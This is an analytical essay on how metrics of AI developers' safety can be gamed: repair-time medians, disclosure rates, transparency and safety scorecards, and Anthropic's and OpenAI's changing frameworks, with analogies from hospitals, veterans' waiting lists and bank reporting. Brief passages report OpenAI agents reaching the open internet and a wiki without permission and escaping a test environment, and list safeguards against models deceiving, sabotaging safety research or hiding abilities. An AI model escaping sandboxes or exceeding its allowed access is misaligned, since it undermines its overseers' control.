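A developer can report a short time to fix by repairing the easy flaws and leaving the hard ones open. Suppose it learns of ten flaws on the same day. It closes four of them, after 4, 6, 8 and 10 days, and the other six are still open at day 90. Outside testers then retest the four fixes and break two.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time to fix, closed cases only | 7 days |
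| Median time to fix, all ten cases | More than 90 days |
| Share closed | 40% |
| Durable-fix rate (fixes that survive retesting, as a share of all ten flaws) | 20% |

The median of ten cases lies midway between the fifth and the sixth. Both are still open, so all we know about the median is that it is over 90 days. The developer could count only the four closed cases and truthfully publish "median time to fix: 7 days". It could also claim a durable fix rate of 50% on the same basis.

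Leaving out open cases even makes a developer look worse for catching up. If it repaired the six old flaws on day 91, the median of its closed cases would jump from 7 days to 91, so a manager judged on that figure would do better by leaving the flaws unrepaired.

The remedy is survival analysis, which statisticians developed largely for medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. Researchers don't know how long those patients will live, only that each survived at least until the study ended. If they left the survivors out, the average would include only patients who had died, and the disease would look deadlier than it is. Repairs look faster than they are when open flaws are left out, for the same reason.

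Flaws rarely all arrive on the same day, and it would be unfair to count a week-old flaw as a failure to fix within 90 days. Survival analysis avoids this by counting each flaw only for the time it has been observed. Suppose that three of the six open flaws have been open for just 7 days. By day 6 the developer has closed two of the ten flaws, so 80% remain open. The three new flaws drop out of the calculation after day 7, leaving five. The developer closes one of those five on day 8, and the estimated share still open falls to 80% × 4/5 = 64%. It closes one of the remaining four on day 10, and the share falls to 64% × 3/4 = 48%. This is the first time the share is below half, so the estimated median time to fix is 10 days. That is much shorter than the 90 days or more in the first version, because half of the developer's backlog is new.

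The estimate assumes the new flaws will turn out like the old ones. A developer could break that assumption by marking its hardest cases "won't fix" and treating them as though they had left the study. These cases should count as still open unless an independent reviewer agrees they were never flaws.

### Ninety days, and then everyone knows

Software companies have faced public deadlines for fixing security flaws for over a decade. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. When Google's researchers let suppliers decide when to reveal a flaw, many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team now gives the supplier 90 days, then publishes the details whether or not there is a fix.

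By July 2025, suppliers had fixed 95.5% of the flaws "under deadline", but Project Zero's count includes some fixes that took more than 90 days. Since February 2015, suppliers have been able to get 14 extra days if they commit to finishing within them. Of the 1,927 flaws from that period, they fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 (12.4%) in the extra time.

Project Zero believes that its deadline made suppliers faster, and its account of the years before the deadline supports this. One supplier's responses became 40% faster over seven years. But there is no comparison group, and Project Zero acknowledges that some suppliers handle its reports before those that have no deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from slower responses to people who set no deadline.

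A deadline does little to make fixes thorough. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reports that about a quarter of the "zero-days" (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists) that researchers caught in 2020 were closely related to flaws already made public. In the first half of 2022, the share was at least 9 of 18 (Stone, 2022). In some of these cases, the supplier had blocked the route that a demonstration attack took, and attackers reached the same flaw by another. In others, later changes undid a sound repair. Developers of WebKit, Apple's browser engine, fixed a flaw in 2013 and accidentally brought it back in 2016, and attackers were using it in 2022. Anyone who calculated the time to fix in 2013 would have got it right and had no reason to check again.

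These shares don't mean that half of all patches fail. Stone counted flaws that attackers had used, and attackers favour flaws with weak patches.

When Project Zero finds a variant of a flaw it has already reported, it adds the details to the old report, which may already be public, and gives the supplier no new deadline (Willis, 2021). A supplier that patches only the reported example therefore risks having the variants published immediately. AI developers could apply the same principle to their own figures by reopening the old case, with its original start date, when a fault comes back. A failed fix would then lengthen the time to fix, whereas opening a new case would credit the developer with two quick repairs.

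Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of sending it (Willis, 2025), so outsiders can see cases while they are still open. On 3 November, its *Reporting Transparency* log for 2026 listed 57 closed reports, 44 open reports within their deadline and 6 overdue. Five of the overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, which is some evidence of the team's independence from its employer.

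The log has enough dates for a survival analysis. The median time to fix is 42 days for the closed reports alone, and the estimated median is about 71 days when the open and overdue reports are included. This treats every closed report as a fix, although the supplier may have declined to fix a few. The log also has a column for the first date on which any user's device was known to have the fix, but the team could fill it in for only 11 of the 57 closed reports.

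### Repair times when AI finds the flaws

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed software flaws this year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, as AI systems found flaws faster than people could fix them. Reported repair times for these flaws have the same weakness as the invented median of 7 days.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that serious flaws found by its model took two weeks to patch on average, but that only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers (14%) had a patch. The average can cover only patched flaws, so it doesn't show how long the other 455 would take. Anthropic acknowledged the low share and reasonably explained that most of the reports were recent and that maintainers patch some flaws without announcing it.

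By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629, about 12% of those reported. The share of real flaws patched is probably higher, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check and may include false alarms. The total also includes recent reports that maintainers have had little time to act on. A chart showing what share of each month's reports had a patch after 30, 60 and 90 days would be easier to interpret.

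Anthropic defines a patched flaw in two ways, which can stop the clock at different times. Its dashboard counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have "created and released" a fix, whereas its glossary requires only that a patch "has landed". A fix merged into a project's main code but not yet released would meet only the glossary's definition. In November, Anthropic also disclosed that it had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its count of reported flaws. Without that note, a reader could have mistaken the smaller total for progress, since removing unpatched duplicates raises the share patched without any new fixes.

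Time to fix doesn't count the harm that a rushed patch can cause. If a patch takes two days to write and causes a three-day outage, the published time to fix is still two days. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Hendrix and Faler see a sign that hurried patches are breaking things in the outages that hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies within a week in mid-November.

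### The four-hour emergency target

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a target later lowered to 95%, and managers could lose their jobs over poor results, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*.

Bevan and Hood reported that some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. The clock started only when a patient came in, so time in the ambulance didn't count, although the patient was still waiting and nobody else could use the ambulance.

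In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) looked for this kind of damage in national hospital data. They found very large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found, surprisingly, that a four-hour target for emergency departments reduced mortality by 14%. The paper compared how patients' departures bunched up just before the four-hour mark with the smoother pattern expected without a target. The target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. It also led doctors to order more treatment and admit more people, perhaps partly because admitting a patient ends the measured wait.

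Gruber and colleagues think the shorter waits saved lives and the extra admissions did not. According to VoxEU, mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, but not in those whose admissions rose most. That comparison can't prove that shorter waits caused the fall in mortality. A later study of more than 5 million English patients is consistent with their view. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

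These findings can all be true. National data can improve while some hospitals hold patients in ambulances. Some of the extra admissions may have been the medical equivalent of a cosmetic fix, ending the recorded wait without curing anybody, but the target could still be worth having because most patients did get care sooner. A spike at the deadline doesn't prove cheating either. The spike at four hours came at least partly from staff working faster, unlike the ambulance services' spike at eight minutes.

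### The Phoenix waiting lists

The US Department of Veterans Affairs wanted its hospitals to see new patients within 14 days, and counted waiting times towards managers' bonuses. In 2014 a retired doctor, Sam Foote, alleged that the hospital in Phoenix was hiding its real waiting times. That May the department's inspector general confirmed that about 1,700 veterans waiting to see a primary care doctor were missing from the official waiting list. For a sample of 226 patients, official data showed an average wait of 24 days for a first appointment, but the inspector general calculated an average of 115 days.

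For patients who were on the system, staff could falsify the start date. One method was to offer the veteran the next free appointment and record it as the date the veteran had wanted. The recorded wait was then zero, even if the appointment was months away. In August the inspector general identified 28 patients who had suffered clinically significant delays, 6 of whom had died, but could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

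Phoenix went much worse than England because its clock was easier to avoid. Managers' careers depended on the target in both places. But an English emergency patient is physically present, and several people record when they arrive and leave. In Phoenix, a veteran's wait officially counted only if a scheduler put them on the list, and it started on whatever date the scheduler typed. AI developers that start the clock when they acknowledge a fault are closer to Phoenix.

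Researchers could also check the English target against deaths, which hospitals can't easily misreport. For an AI fault, the nearest equivalent is a retest by someone who gains nothing if the fix passes.

The biggest difference may be that English hospitals could meet their target honestly, while staff in Phoenix could only miss theirs or lie. Moving patients through 21 minutes faster is hard but possible. Phoenix would have had to cut its average wait from 115 days to 14 without enough doctors, and a department audit concluded in June 2014 that the 14-day target had not been attainable.

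A rule that gave AI developers a day to produce a durable fix would put their engineers in the same position, because retraining takes weeks while an instruction change takes hours. A day is a reasonable limit for stopping the harm. The durable fix needs a separate, longer limit and should count as done only when a retest no longer finds the fault.

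## Reading a disclosure rate when the total is secret

A fast, lasting repair reassures outsiders only about the flaws they hear of. The disclosure rate, the share of known flaws that a developer publishes, is meant to show how many they don't hear of. But only the developer knows the total, and it can change it without telling anyone.

Suppose a developer knows of 40 flaws in its models and publishes 10. The table shows how its disclosure rate changes under different policies. All the figures are invented.

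| What the developer does | Flaws known | Flaws published | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Tests less | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Logs and publishes 40 trivial flaws | 80 | 50 | 63% |
| Publishes everything, late and vaguely | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Tests harder and publishes more | 80 | 15 | 19% |

A developer can raise its disclosure rate by testing less if it cuts the tests that turn up flaws it wouldn't publish, and it probably has a good idea which tests those are. Staff who don't report flaws they notice have the same effect, because the company never learns of those flaws. The developer can also raise the rate by publishing trivial flaws, because a misspelt menu counts as much as an agent that deletes files.

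A late or vague disclosure is harder to object to, because the developer has still disclosed the flaw. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' posts on the German wiki about four months after the agents wrote them, but an annual rate would still count that as a disclosure. Arnold and Llerena note that existing American reporting laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. In its first summary of the Hugging Face breach, which was voluntary, OpenAI didn't say how hard the test environment was to escape or how long the company took to notice. It later published much more, but a disclosure rate would have counted the summary alone as a full disclosure.

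The last row of the table is the most worrying because this developer finds twice as many flaws as before and publishes 50% more, yet its disclosure rate falls from 25% to 19%.

Outside researchers can calculate a developer's disclosure rate for the flaws they reported to it, even if the developer keeps its total secret. If they have records of 30 such flaws and the developer has published 12 of them, the rate is 40%. That rate is weak evidence of how often the developer discloses flaws that only its staff have seen, which are the easiest to hide.

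### Why silence ought to be bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to expect companies to reveal everything even if no law requires it. Imagine five developers whose test results would earn them safety ratings of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 from customers. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each is average and rate it 50. The developers at 90 and 70 therefore publish to get higher ratings. Customers now know that the silent developers average 30, so the one at 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 20, so the one at 30 also publishes. Only the developer at 10 is left, and customers can infer its rating from its silence.

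Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if customers can check what a company publishes, publishing is free, and customers know that every company has results to publish. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that if customers can't tell whether a silent company has any results, a company with bad results can pass for one that has none.

A simple case shows how much a company can hide. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a company knows its own quality with probability q. A company that knows its quality can publish it or stay silent, but it cannot lie, and no company can prove that it doesn't know. If outsiders give a silent company a rating of t, a company that knows its quality will publish it only if it is above t.

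The silent companies are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − q don't know their quality, which averages 1/2. A share qt know it and are hiding it, and their quality averages t/2. Outsiders who reason correctly will set t to the average of the whole group:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

which gives

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

At q = 0.5, t is about 0.41. Of 100 companies, 50 don't know their quality and average 0.5, while about 21 know their quality is below 0.41 and average about 0.21. Together, the 71 silent companies average about 0.41, matching t as they should.

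| Chance that a company knows its quality | It hides quality below | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Required testing and logging move companies down this table. When the chance that a company knows its quality rises from 50% to 90%, silence falls by more than half. The number of companies hiding a result hardly changes (from 21 in 100 to 22), because more companies now have something to hide. But they can no longer hide results between 0.24 and 0.41, and customers have much better reason to suspect a company that stays silent.

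A real developer has more ways to hide results than the companies in this model, which have one result each. A developer with 40 flaws can publish 10 and let people believe there were no others.

### Duties that reward not looking

It might seem simpler to make companies publish whatever they find. On its own, that rule can leave everyone knowing less.

Suppose q is 0.5 and a company that cares only about its rating decides privately whether to test. If publishing is voluntary, a company that doesn't test is rated 0.41. One that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so its rating averages 0.59 and testing is worthwhile. Now suppose a law requires every company that tests to publish the result. Outsiders will then assume that a silent company hasn't tested, and rate it 0.5. A company that tests also averages 0.5, because it can no longer hide bad results. Testing costs money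 and doesn't raise the average rating, so the company doesn't test. A company that already suspects a bad result has even more reason not to test.

This is why Arnold and Llerena warn about reporting duties that depend on a risk assessment with no minimum standards. The danger is smaller than the arithmetic suggests, since developers also test to build better products. Still, a law that requires disclosure needs to require testing too. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company is worse off for having tested. A regulator could still learn from such reports, but customers could not use them to choose between developers.

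### When banks reported everything

Lawmakers can also punish failure to disclose directly, and banking shows how that can go wrong. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Since 1996 they have also had to report anything they consider suspicious. The rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that criminals can't work around a definition.

Takáts (2006) observes in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that regulators fined banks for failing to report transfers that turned out to be money laundering, but not for reporting innocent customers. His model shows how this can make the reports useless. In an invented example, 100 of a bank's 10,000 transfers are laundering, and its checks flag 90% of those along with 10% of the legitimate ones. If the bank reports only the flagged transfers, it files 1,080 reports, of which 90 (one in 12) concern laundering. If it reports all 10,000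 transfers, only one report in 100 concerns laundering, and the authorities learn nothing about which ones do.

Whether the bank reports every transfer depends on the size of the fine. Only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged transfers are laundering. If the authorities would catch one in ten of those, the chance that an unreported transfer leads to a fine is 1 in 8,920. Each report costs $50, so the bank saves money by reporting everything if the fine is more than $446,000.

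In the model, raising fines therefore increases prosecutions at first and later reduces them. Takáts also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities will investigate harder and a bank that fails to report is more likely to be fined. If they caught one in five in the example, a fine of $223,000 would be enough to make the bank report everything.

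American figures fit the model. The number of suspicious-activity reports that banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines rose steeply. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, worried in 2005 that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But these are national totals from a period when the September 2001 attacks changed law enforcement, so they can't establish that the extra reports caused the decline in prosecutions.

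FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports from all types of institution, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Only 11.7% of the investigations opened by the tax authority's criminal division began with a filing from a bank or similar business, but 88.6% had at least one filing about the main suspect. The second figure is weaker evidence of usefulness than it seems, because institutions also file over 20 million routine cash reports a year, and a filing about a suspect may have added nothing to the investigation. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 91% called the data valuable, though FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit what the survey can show.

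European evidence is less favourable. Nazzari (2025), in *From (Possible) Detection to Action*, found that one in 16 Italian reports between 2009 and 2021 added relevant information to an existing criminal case, and one in 99 led to a new investigation. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, compared 28 EU countries, in which reports per person more than tripled on average between 2006 and 2014. Countries with more reports had more convictions, but the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for lasting differences between countries and a shared trend over time. Reports may still help to convict people of other crimes, such as drug trafficking, which the comparison didn't count.

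Pressure on banks to report suspicious transactions doesn't always produce low-quality reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. One possible explanation is that an inspector can look at how a bank chooses what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case punishes only omissions. However, *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concludes that Italian bankers probably do report too much.

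According to *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, people have often treated the number of reports as a proxy for how well the system works. A regulator that judged AI developers by how many flaws they disclosed would make the same mistake, and developers could flood it with reports more cheaply than banks can because their own models can write them. In the banking example, cutting the cost of a report from $50 to $5 lowers the fine at which flooding begins from $446,000 to $44,600.

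Takáts's remedies include lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee would look odd in AI safety, but asking a person to explain why each flaw matters would have a similar effect. Reporting serious flaws would also take slightly more work, so the explanation should be short.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't need the secret total because its graders ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses and give a point for each yes, rather than measuring the share disclosed. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. It has 34 questions about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model itself and its release, and 36 about how people use it and what the company does afterwards.

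Seven companies wrote their own reports for the graders. The graders compiled the other six from public information, with an AI agent searching alongside them. For a typical company, the agent found something the humans had missed on 13 questions and missed something they had found on 8, so a public disclosure can still be very hard to find. Two graders scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond to their scores, which rose by almost 10 points on average before the graders finalised them.

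The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but both the questions and the list of companies had changed a great deal. Only 9 of the 100 questions were unchanged and 55 were new, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms that several were graded more strictly. Four of the 13 companies were newcomers, which averaged about 22, while the nine returning companies averaged about 49. Wan and colleagues give enough figures to calculate the change for eight of those nine, an average fall of about 6 points. But IBM rose by 31 points to 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Mistral fell by 37 to 18.

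The details are better evidence of growing secrecy. Fourteen companies wrote reports for the index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Changes to the index's questions cannot explain why a company would withhold a fact it used to give.

Companies often say that disclosure would harm them, which is another reason unravelling fails. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary. The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

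Companies can also score higher by putting more effort into the index. Those that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, partly because they revealed things no outsider could have found. Nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples the graders supplied. This is hardly cheating, and the information is now public, but a company that is just as open with its customers could score lower because it didn't have time to fill in the form.

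Under one rule, a company can earn a point by saying that it doesn't have a piece of information and naming the party that does. This is fair to a developer that rents its computers and can't measure their electricity use, but it gives companies less reason to ask for the information. A company usually also gets the point if a contract forbids disclosure and it is clear about that obligation. A developer could therefore withhold information without losing the point by agreeing to such a contract.

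The total score is too broad to show how well a developer corrects mistakes. Seven of the 100 questions concern monitoring after release, including whether the company discloses major security incidents and cases of misuse. Google outscored OpenAI 41 to 35 overall but satisfied three of those seven questions, while OpenAI satisfied five. Even satisfying all seven wouldn't show what share of its known incidents a company had disclosed.

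### Who publishes safety results

Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their model, according to Wan and colleagues. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index found a similar gap in the results developers reported for seven well-known models. Almost all frontier developers publish scores on shared tests of abilities such as coding and mathematics, but most results on nine shared tests of safety and responsible behaviour were missing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the nine, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists attempts to get harmful answers from it.

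These findings show which developers publish results that outsiders can compare, but not which developers run the tests. Stanford HAI says the leading developers do run internal safety evaluations but rarely disclose them in a comparable form. A blank could mean that the developer never ran that test, preferred one of its own, or disliked the result. A developer that ran all nine tests and published its best two results would look more open than one that ran a single test and published it.

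Dye's model suggests that readers should judge a missing result more harshly when the developer probably has one, but knowing that a company tests its models doesn't establish that it ran a particular test. Developers could settle this by listing every safety test they ran on a model, including those whose results they don't publish. The findings are also dated, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

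## Reading scorecard grades and the commitments behind them

A missing test result does a developer little harm unless somebody notices it and marks the developer down. Scorecard publishers do this, and they reduce their findings to a grade that people can understand without reading a safety report. But a grade combines what a company does with what it has written about itself, and the writing is much easier to improve.

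The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. The institute wants the index to put "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards, so it deliberately creates Goodhart pressure, an incentive to raise the grade whether or not safety improves.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies in six domains. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for 37 indicators, on topics such as bug bounties and the military use of AI, and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged these grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six scores into an overall grade for each company. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus moves a grade by about 0.3.

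| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current Harms | 9 | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential Safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | F |
| Information Sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D |
| Overall | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |

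Meta came fourth with a D+, followed by Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with a D- each. DeepSeek and Mistral failed, as xAI did.

Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked, so one might give the most weight to how a company handled real incidents and another to its test scores. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or a split between As and Fs.

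Small differences of opinion between reviewers can change a company's overall letter grade. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, with a score 0.02 below the value of a C+. (The institute's own text still calls it a C+ in one place.) Suppose three reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C. OpenAI's overall score would have been about 0.04 higher (0.7 ÷ 3 ÷ 6), and it would have kept its C+. Anyone comparing two editions should therefore use the scores, not the letters.

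The evidence came from public documents, news reports, outside test results and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. The institute admits that it cannot verify companies' statements and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. When it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, no outsider knew that OpenAI's staff had seen agents on the open internet without permission in late May. OpenAI therefore came top in Risk Assessment on evidence that omitted the most relevant thing its staff had recently learned about its models.

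The reviewers' opinions also matter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several prominent members of the panel share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's account of a model release in February. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Her grades may have been fair, but outsiders can't check them.

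Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. Mistral has a point, because one indicator covers whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company can hardly do that once anyone can download the model. But Mistral had also failed to publish the safety framework it promised in 2024, which has nothing to do with open weights.

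The AI Safety Index is in one respect easier to compare across editions than the transparency index. The Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, both on current harms, while the transparency index's graders replaced more than half their questions in a year.

### What it takes to move up a grade

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has and however hard it is to improve. A company that raises its Information Sharing grade from a D (1.0) to a B (3.0) gains 0.33 overall (2.0 ÷ 6), or about one grade step, and can do so without changing any model. Alibaba Cloud, which has a D in that domain, would rise from 0.87 (D-) to 1.20 (D). It could gain the same 0.33 by raising its Current Harms grade by two letters, but that would probably require safer products.

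Five of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern things a company can sign, endorse or fill in:

- a questionnaire for the G7 group of rich countries about safety practices
- the EU's code of practice
- the safety commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul
- an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence
- the survey for the index itself

Some of these involve real work, since companies' answers to the G7 questionnaire become public and the EU code has reporting deadlines. The superintelligence statement and the survey are more awkward, because the institute organised both and is therefore grading companies partly on whether they cooperate with it.

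A survey response can also help in other domains. Google DeepMind and Meta shared details of their whistleblowing policies in theirs, and three of the four indicators in Governance and Accountability are about whistleblowing.

xAI did not answer the survey this time, for the first time since the first edition. Its overall score is 0.05 below a D-. Since 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, going from a D to a D+ in Information Sharing would have been about enough to turn its failing grade into a pass. Answering might not have earned it that much, because the reviewers decide how much each indicator counts. But a company that wanted a better headline would certainly start with the survey before trying to improve its models.

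Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the growing number of responses "shows that they care". The response rate can't show whether companies care about safety or about the grade, but their answers are useful either way. OpenAI, for example, answered that no written policy required it to notify any external body about serious incidents, which probably didn't help its grade. If reviewers penalize such answers more than silence, companies will stop giving them.

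By a generous count, seven of the 37 indicators concern whether people notice, admit and fix mistakes. They cover bug bounties, the response to major incidents, incident reporting, internal monitoring and the three whistleblowing topics. The institute publishes its evidence on those seven in full, and that evidence is a better guide to correctability than the overall grade.

### A scorecard for documents

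The French nonprofit SaferAI grades only companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that state which risks trigger which safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if its measures are exemplary. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

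Readers can see why a company got its score more easily from weighted criteria than from a reviewer's private judgement. The criteria also show companies what to write in their policies. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. A company in that position could raise its score by hiring a good policy writer. If it then kept the new commitments, the rating would have served its purpose.

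The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence in the Safety Frameworks domain of its scorecard, although its reviewers do their own grading. Both scorecards rank Anthropic's framework first. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide, because they share so much material.

### Promises that are hard to break

Graders read companies' frameworks, so a company has a reason to write one that looks demanding but lets it do what it already planned.

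Commitments with vague thresholds are hard to check. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index complained that companies rarely put numbers on the thresholds meant to trigger stronger safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives no threshold. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that the company would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". He may well mean it, but nobody else can tell whether the company's belief has changed.

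A company can also make its promise depend on what its rivals do. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute notes that neither promised to go first or defined what would trigger a pause. If four companies each agree to stop once the other three have, all four can continue without breaking their promises.

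It also matters who decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. At Google DeepMind, reviewers couldn't work out who has the authority to halt a release independently of the executives. xAI's framework names no such body.

Finally, a company can change a commitment before it has to keep it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels with matching safeguards and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's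 explanation that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

The index's reviewers also found that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently, that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

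There is a reasonable case for the change. If one company stops and its rivals don't, the world may get the same dangerous models a little later from people who care less about safety. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent, and version 3.0 includes regular risk reports and external review. Anthropic also changed the policy openly, which is much better than keeping the pledge on paper and ignoring it. But a pledge to stop is valuable mainly because it applies when stopping would hurt the company. If a company may withdraw the pledge because competitors are moving fast, outsiders should expect it to do so in the situation the pledge was meant for.

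Anthropic still got a B- for its framework, the highest grade of the nine. Reviewers credited its detailed definitions, risk tiers and threat modelling, which were real advantages over rivals with vaguer frameworks or none. The reviewers' written comments make clear that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, but a reader who saw only the grade would not learn this.

The policy also changes faster than the scorecard. Anthropic issued four versions in the 29 months before version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The last took effect after the index's reviewers had received their evidence. Some of those changes may be trivial, and a company should correct a bad policy quickly. But a grade without a version number may refer to a document that no longer applies.

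### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish. One of the first disputes about this requirement concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but couldn't rule it out.

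The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to follow its own framework. The framework required extra safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

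OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It said its tests, backed by the judgement of internal experts, had found no long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxies.

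OpenAI's reading could be right. A model that can't work alone for long is presumably less able to do something its developers don't want, so it would make sense to require fewer safeguards for it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

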